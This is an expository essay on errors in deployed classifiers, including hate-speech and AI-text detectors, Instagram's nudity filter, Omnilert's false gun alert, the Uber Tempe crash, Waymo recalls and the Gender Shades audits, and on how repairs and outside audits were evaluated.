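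*Checking HateCheck* (2022) tested whether retraining a classifier on some kinds of HateCheck test case would improve it on others. Accuracy improved on the held-back kinds and on identity groups that the training had left out. But it fell when the researchers held back a whole family of related tests, and it also fell on ordinary hate-speech data, because the classifier had partly learned what HateCheck sentences look like.

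Jigsaw is about to close Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another system. The announcement attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool for this job, and doesn't mention biased scores.

A website that switches to another classifier may block quite different comments, even if it keeps the same threshold. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* describes a test of Perspective and six other systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1.3 million sentences. The systems varied widely in strictness.

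Perspective's closure also takes away a tool that many researchers have used to measure how toxic a collection of text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that depends on such services. Once the service is gone, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check whether its last version still gave "I am a gay man" too high a toxicity score.

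### A correct label and a wrong removal

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity flagged the post, and Facebook (now Meta) removed it without human review.

The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Board pointed out that Facebook's rules allowed nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken the case and October's annual awareness campaign had ended. Facebook then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board disagreed and ruled against the removal in January 2021.

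Unlike in the Google Photos failures, the classifier gave the right label, since the photographs did show nudity. But the system missed the exception because Facebook's software did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left of the image. A more accurate nudity detector would still have removed the post.

Raising the threshold would have been a poor fix because a clear medical photograph may well score higher for nudity than a blurred pornographic one. The system needed another source of information, in this case the writing on the picture.

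The Board asked Facebook to improve its reading of text on images, to let users appeal automated decisions to a person, and to check a representative sample of automated removals for mistakes. Checking a sample would have been the most useful for measuring the fix, because it would have produced an error rate. Facebook had learned of this mistake only because the Board took the case.

In July 2021, Meta deployed a change to how Instagram detects text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), over 30 days in February and March 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that Instagram would previously have removed automatically. The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2024) gives a figure of 3,500 for 30 days in 2023, and also mentions a new classifier that looks for health content in pictures. The larger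 number may cover both changes.

Meta's repair combined a filter with human review. The figures show that it affected many posts besides the one that prompted it, but not how often it was right. If reviewers restored nearly all of the 2,500 posts, the change prevented many wrongful removals, but if they removed most of them, it mainly gave the reviewers more work. Judging the fix would also require knowing how many breast-cancer posts the system still removed without review.

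The Oversight Board continued to see related mistakes. Its *Breast Self-Exam* concerns an animated video that a user in Spain posted on Facebook in 2014. Meta removed the video for nudity nine years later, when fewer than 500 people had seen it, and admitted the error after the Board raised it. The Board decided the case in December 2023, according to Meta's *Breast Self-Exam* (2023). The Board has also dealt with the removal of a post about checking for testicular cancer, which the health exception should have protected.

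These cases suggest that the exception for health content was still unreliable in places the repair may not have reached. They are limited evidence of how well the repair worked, because Meta had improved the detection of text in Instagram posts, while the self-examination case involved a video on Facebook. It's also unclear what prompted the video's removal after so long.

The Board's decision on the video also records how Meta responded to its earlier requests. Meta provided evidence that it had improved text detection. It said it already sampled automated removals but published nothing to demonstrate this, and it declined to guarantee that users could appeal to a person.

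### OpenAI withdraws its detector

A classifier can also be too inaccurate for any of these repairs to fix. On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy".

When OpenAI released its classifier for AI-written text, it reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the tool identified 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. Suppose a teacher ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and got the same rates. It would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

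Changing the threshold could not have fixed the classifier. OpenAI had already set the threshold to keep false positives low, and the classifier missed 74% of AI-written texts. Raising the threshold further would have protected more honest students but missed even more AI-written texts.

OpenAI had warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and could be extremely confident in wrong answers on text unlike its training data. It also said that the classifier should not be the main basis for a decision. OpenAI ended the classifier's errors by withdrawing it, but schools could still use other companies' detectors.

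### Essays by non-native English writers

In the spring of 2023, Turnitin alerted Taylor Hahn, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, about a student's paper. More than 16,000 institutions used the program to check for plagiarism and, since that April, for AI-written text. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported the case alongside research suggesting that detectors were biased against people writing in a second language.

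*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-generated. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and only two were flagged by none.

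Liang and colleagues thought the cause was *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Common words in a predictable order give a low score. AI-written text often has low perplexity, and so does text by people writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them. The share flagged as AI-written rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. Altering the same essays tests the cause more directly than comparing two groups of writers. The test has a flaw, though, because ChatGPT had rewritten parts of the text, so a detector that flagged the new version was not entirely wrong.

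The original comparison also has weaknesses. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the others from American schoolchildren, so the two groups differed in age, task and source as well as language. Both samples were small. But a gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be chance, and the seven detectors are unfit to judge a group of writers when they flag most of the essays those writers wrote themselves.

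Turnitin responded that false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). If this is right, refusing short texts would be sensible, but the evidence came from the company that sells the detector. The same paper notes anecdotal reports that detectors also misjudge autistic writers. A minimum length might not help these writers if their style is the cause.

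A student accused in this way has little evidence to dispute. A plagiarism checker can show the passage the student copied, but a detector gives only a verdict and a score, which the teacher can't check against a source.

### Tests of current detectors

Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then, at least on the human writing in recent tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts, and neither made a mistake. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero again raised no false alarms, while Originality.ai raised 19.

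The largest of these tests, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), counted false alarms on 20,100 web pages from a control period. The fourth version of Pangram flagged two of the pages, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593.

| Test | Human texts | False alarms by Pangram | False alarms by another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 0 (GPTZero) |
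| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 (GPTZero), 19 (Originality.ai) |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | 1,593 (open detector) |

Finding no false alarms means less in a small test. If a detector raises none on 200 texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Epoch AI's 495 passages also provide weaker evidence than 495 passages by different authors would, because each author contributed five, and a detector that misjudges an author's style may well misjudge all five. The test on web pages provides much stronger evidence. A rate of one in 10,000 would be about 900 times lower than the one OpenAI reported in 2023.

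Error rates differ widely between detectors. On the same web pages, the open detector's false-alarm rate was nearly 8%, so a teacher who uses a free detector can't rely on results for Pangram. A detector with few false alarms can still miss AI-written text. In a test of languages other than English, Pangram found 71% of the AI-written texts, and the open detector found 36%.

None of the three tests in the table repeats the comparison that caused the alarm in 2023, because web pages and published authors are not a sample of students writing in a second language. GradPilot's *AI detector false positive rates compared* cites Pangram's own figures, which are no false positives on the original TOEFL essays and a rate of about 0.03% across four collections of second-language writing. The TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so any developer could have used them to build or adjust a detector.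 A perfect score on them shows only that Pangram gets those essays right. An independent test on new second-language essays would be better evidence.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) tests 13 publicly available detectors, unmodified, on academic writing by non-native speakers. It does not include Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, so its results apply more to the free tools a teacher might find online than to the products that universities buy.

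We also can't tell from the better results which repair worked. Pangram is not a corrected version of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, most of which relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The newer products may differ from those detectors in model, training data and thresholds all at once, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences as Dixon and colleagues separated the effect of the chosen passages from that of the random ones.

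Institutions that use a detector can change its error rate without changing the classifier. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* describes a method in which an institution chooses a false-positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%, and then sets each detector's threshold to meet it. Pangram was the only detector tested that still caught most AI-written text under a strict limit. The method works only if the human texts used to set the threshold resemble the ones the institution will receive. A threshold set on essays by native speakers may have a different false-positive rate on essays by other writers.

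A detector's false-positive rate also depends on how an institution interprets its labels. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely labeled a human essay "AI". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted its lower-confidence verdicts, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

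Applicants usually submit several essays, which raises the risk again. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, an honest applicant with five essays has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. If the errors instead depend on a person's writing style, fewer applicants would be flagged, but some of them would have several essays flagged. An admissions officer might then take the repeated alarms as confirmation, even though the same mistake caused them all.

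## Official investigations: weapon detectors and driverless cars

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with three friends and a bag of Doritos. A program that searches the school's camera footage for guns raised an alarm. The first police officer arrived 19 minutes later. Officers, many with guns drawn, made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and found no weapon. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education then investigated. Because its staff could question the people involved and request records, much more is known about this error than about the gorilla labels in Google Photos.

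### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The school system bought the program, called Omnilert, in 2023 to examine frames from its existing cameras. The three-year contract was worth $2.6 million. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff in the central office review each alert. If they validate it, they call the police, and if they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

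Omnilert's employees look at the picture before that. The employees approved this one and passed it on, according to the students' later lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026). The rest of the sequence comes from the school system's timeline, except the 7.21 entry, which comes from the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
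| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | Dispatchers send officers to the school |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Officials said the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled. According to the inspector general's explanation, reported by the Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook a second text cancelling the first. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

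Human reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed officers still came. Fifteen people had received it, ten of them in the police department, and a cancellation has to reach everyone who might act on the original. If Omnilert had sent the alert only to the reviewers until they decided, the principal would have had nothing to forward. This approach would delay the warning to everyone else by a minute or two when the gun is real.

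### How often the alarms are real

The inspector general says Omnilert searches footage from 9,500 cameras, while the school system says "over 7,000". Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police.

The plaintiffs treat this as a false-positive share of more than 99%, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That is probably close, but the two figures measure different things, because a camera might correctly spot a police officer's pistol without anyone needing to call the police.

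The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). If he is right, that is about 4,400 a year, or an average of one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras. Even at that low rate, nearly all the alarms are false because guns are so rare in schools.

According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert also carried a confidence rating of 90%. If many of the other alerts had similar ratings, the ratings are poorly calibrated. Neither the inspector general nor anyone else has reported how many real guns passed the cameras without an alert.

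### Two explanations and a change of procedure

The inspector general and the company disagree about the cause of the alarm. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held an unidentified object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson said the light on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun.

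Both explanations could be true, but they predict different errors. If the hand caused the false alarm, Omnilert may also raise alarms when pupils take phones and wallets out of their pockets. If the light caused it, the next false alarm may come from another shiny packet in the evening. Somebody could test this by filming the same pose with an empty hand and with a phone, and then filming the same bag in different light. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

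The inspector general also concluded that Omnilert showed no bias, reasoning that it looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather, whose family is Black, still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is weak, because Google's Cloud Vision wasn't given anybody's race either, yet its label for a thermometer changed when AlgorithmWatch changed the colour of the hand holding it. Comparing Omnilert's false alarms for people with different skin tones who hold the same objects in the same way would test for racial bias.

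About a week after the incident, the school system announced "retraining" for staff. Administrators and police received this training in November. The school system had told investigators that principals were trained before Omnilert went live, but it could not produce attendance logs. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

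These are sensible responses to what went wrong between 7.06 and 7.17, but none of them changes what Omnilert flags. The company and the school system both maintained that the program had worked properly. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. In other words, it sets a low threshold and relies on people to catch false alarms.

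In November 2025, police searched another Baltimore County school, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025), which relays a local television report. It is unclear whether reviewers had approved the alert. If they had, paying closer attention to cancellations would not have prevented the search.

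The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers on 17 November 2026, alleging negligence, false arrest and civil rights violations. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they want damages and an order that stops the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. They also dispute the innocent account of the principal's conduct, claiming she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on these claims. Omnilert has apologised for what the students went through and now also says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

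### When reviewers agree with the detector, and when they see nothing

In December 2025, a rival gun detector called ZeroEyes flagged a pupil's clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes employs reviewers, many of them former soldiers and police officers, to check every detection before it alerts a school. They approved this one, and the school locked down. The company said the pupil, who was in costume for a dress-up day, had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

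At Kenwood, the failure came after the school system's reviewers had recognised the crisps. In Florida, the reviewers mistook the clarinet for a rifle, as the classifier had. They had looked at much the same picture, so whatever caused the classifier's error could have misled them too. They were also choosing under pressure between a needless lockdown and a possible shooting. A second opinion would be more independent if it used other information, such as a different camera angle or a call to the school's music teacher.

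Even very good reviewers would let some false alarms through. If Baltimore County does have 4,400 false alarms a year and its reviewers wrongly approve one in a thousand, police would respond to about four harmless objects a year, each time believing that a trained person had confirmed a gun.

Reviewers can't help when the detector sends no alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert, but it sent no alert. The school district said the gunman had not been close enough to the cameras for the program to get an accurate reading. If so, more cameras might have helped, but a lower threshold or more training examples might not have, since the picture may not have shown enough of the gun.

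### The Uber crash in Tempe

Neither side in Baltimore published a record of what the program had computed about the picture. Investigators of a fatal crash in 2018 had a record of what the car's software had computed, timed to fractions of a second. On the night of 18 March, a car that Uber was using to test driverless software in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

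The car's radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
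| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its category. It assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane, for example, but gave an object labelled "other" no goal. Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then treated Herzberg as a new object and predicted that she would stay where she was.

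She was crossing steadily. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers almost eight metres in 5.6 seconds, which is more than the width of two lanes. A straight line extended through her past positions would have led into the car's path. If the software had given her a consistent label, even a wrong one, it might have kept enough of those positions to detect this.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing the street, though it could still predict their movement if it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

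The software computed 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that the car could no longer steer round her. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because the software raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the person in the driver's seat time to take over.

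The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on a human to catch the software's errors but did not do enough to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works correctly.

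Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person in each test car. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

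This is strong evidence that the changes fixed the failure on the reported input. The change in how the software handles earlier positions should also help with other objects that are hard to classify, because it removes a step that turned a wrong label into a wrong path. But a replay of one crash can't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily, the problem the delay was meant to solve. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, so the revised system never built up a long public record.

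### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and past its entire left side, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

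Waymo gave its account of the cause in a December recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to stop the cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, and those features had caused no known trouble of this kind. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

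After the update, a car would correctly stop or slow for a school bus, but the new prediction method would sometimes indicate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, past the flashing lights.

The defect behind the recall therefore lay in predicting intentions and setting priorities, not in recognising a bus. A more accurate classifier would have helped little, as with the breast-cancer post that Instagram removed. The error arose when an update to one part of the system made an older, apparently harmless part behave badly, so testing either part alone could have missed it.

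Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in cars passing buses. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed new software that gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software when Waymo filed the notice on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions.

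### School-bus incidents after the repair

By then, another Waymo car had already passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year there as of 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete. The school district's police chief told FOX Business that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025).

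The district also complained of five incidents in November, after Waymo first announced software changes. These are harder to interpret because Waymo was rolling out the update until 17 November, and some of the cars may still have been running the old version.

On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the hours as 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply. The district said Waymo refused. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the company's cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

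A pause would certainly have prevented violations during those hours, whatever their cause. It would also have made the taxis unavailable for more than eight hours each school day.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, this time after checking with a remote worker. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked the worker, in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

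Human review introduced the error in this case. If the car had stayed where it was, it would have obeyed the law. The repair described in the recall applied to what the software does when it computes that the car is blocking a bus, and there is no sign that this played any part on 12 January. Waymo could guard against a wrong answer by having the car wait whenever either its own sensors or the remote worker detects active signals, but the car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus unnecessarily.

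Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop. This makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers believable, but one stop is weak evidence of how often human drivers or Waymo's cars do this. Waymo wrote in its recall notice that its safety board looked at rates for human drivers, but gave no figures.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether the 2025 update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying it opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the date of the remedy. NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into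 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Both statements can be true, and neither contains a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. Even if the update had halved the rate of violations, most of them could easily have occurred in the longer period after it. A fair comparison would divide the incidents in each period by the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo is in the best position to count those encounters, but it has not published the number.

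The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but about a quarter to a third of that time fell in the summer holidays. Violations also lead to citations only if a camera or an officer records them. If the improvement is real, it may have come from later software updates, better instructions for remote workers or something else.

No one has yet determined what caused the incidents after the repair. They might include cases of the original defect that the update missed, mistakes by remote workers like the one on 12 January, and faults that nobody has described yet. The NTSB is also still investigating. Until one of the agencies reports, it isn't possible to tell whether Waymo's repair failed or whether it fixed one problem but left others.

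### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo did restrict its service in response to other failures. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo further limited the conditions in which its cars could operate that same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

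Here too, the classifier had detected the hazard but the car still responded wrongly. The restriction did not change that behaviour, but it made cars less likely to encounter a flood. Waymo described it as an interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles and was still working on a final one when it filed the recall in May. A restriction can be applied within hours, which is a great advantage when a software repair may take months. But it depends on accurate forecasts and maps, and weather forecasts do not cover floods caused by burst water mains.

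The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a freeway lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A recognition failure would distinguish this recall from the bus and flood recalls, which had other causes.

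Waymo restricted freeway driving (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). From 16 June it also updated the software so that the cars could detect and avoid freeway construction zones (recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Freeway service resumed that summer, and then cars began entering closed lanes again (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

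AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US and filed another recall on 19 November while it worked on a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

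A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, so the restriction was certain to work for as long as it lasted. The June software update was supposed to make the restriction unnecessary, but by autumn it had clearly not removed all such errors. The update may still have helped, but nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars avoided in between. A restriction also makes it harder to tell whether a repair is ready, because cars that stay off the freeway encounter no freeway construction zones. Waymo can test repairs in simulations, on closed tracks or in cars with a safety driver instead, but the June update had presumably passed some tests of that kind too.

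Some hazards have no fixed location, so a company can't avoid them by keeping its cars out of certain areas. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Like Uber's software in Tempe, the car seems to have lost earlier information that it still needed.

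Waymo changed its software to address this, starting in mid-September and finishing on 6 November. A map couldn't solve the problem because an officer may have to direct traffic at any junction where the lights fail or two cars collide.

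## Outside audits repeated after the developer's fix

A repeated audit lets outsiders compare a classifier's error rates before and after the developer's fix. The auditor runs the classifier on inputs with known answers, counts the errors, and runs the same inputs again after the fix. Because the auditor counts errors on the same inputs both times, a lower error rate can't come from easier photographs or fewer complaints, as it could with the case reports about Google Photos. Nobody outside Waymo can make this comparison for its repair, because the company has not published how often its cars encounter a stopped school bus.

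Repeating the same audit can mislead, because the classifier may have improved only on that test. Suppose an auditor finds 90 errors in 300 photos, and only 10 after the fix. The developer may have corrected the cause, or may have found the same 300 photos and trained the classifier on them. The auditor could check by testing the classifier on 300 similar photos that the developer has never seen. About 10 errors would suggest that the developer corrected the cause, and about 90 would suggest that the classifier had only learned the original photos.

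### Gender Shades

Several companies sell software that labels a face in a photo "male" or "female". *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, in April and May 2017. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test faces and 86.2% of another, so a service could score well on either and still fail often on darker faces.

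The researchers built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". About 270 were darker-skinned women.

IBM's service mislabelled the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would have mislabelled about 50% of the women. The disparity was hard to see from IBM's overall error rate of 12.1%.

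To test whether differences in portrait quality between parliaments explained the gap, the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses and whose members included many people in both skin groups. The gap remained, with Microsoft's classifier mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

### The same faces a year later

The three companies received the paper in December 2017, before its public release. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service mislabelled.

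| Service and year | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Face++, 2018 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
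| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, and none did worse on lighter-skinned men. Face++ did slightly worse on darker-skinned men, a difference of about two people.

These changes are far too large to be chance, though the exact rates are less certain. Microsoft's 1.5% represents about four of the 270 darker-skinned women. If those 270 were a random sample of darker-skinned women, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 4%. The percentages also leave out any face that a service failed to detect, so a service that stopped detecting difficult faces would appear to improve.

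In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those the named companies had in 2017. This suggests that naming a company made it act, because a general improvement in the technology should have reached Amazon and Kairos too. But nobody had run this test on either company in 2017, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, yet its service still mislabelled more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women.

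### What changed inside the services

IBM wrote that AI systems are "only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft made a similar statement. Both implied that they had added more varied photos, but neither published enough detail to separate the effect of new photos from that of a new training method. Jigsaw's researchers had isolated the effect of their new data by training one version on carefully chosen passages and another on random ones.

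The auditors had not given the photos to the companies, but the paper described the collection well enough for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. IBM replicated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that the outside auditors found. The rates differed partly because IBM counted only the faces on which its service was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every label the service returned.

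IBM's figure would fairly describe a product that returned no label for uncertain faces, but a customer who uses every label would get results closer to the auditors' figure. Comparing the two figures also requires knowing how many darker-skinned women IBM's threshold excluded.

The 17% error rate is some evidence that IBM did not simply train on the test portraits, because a network that had learned them should have done far better. Microsoft's and Face++'s low error rates could have come from either a general fix or a narrow one for the test portraits.

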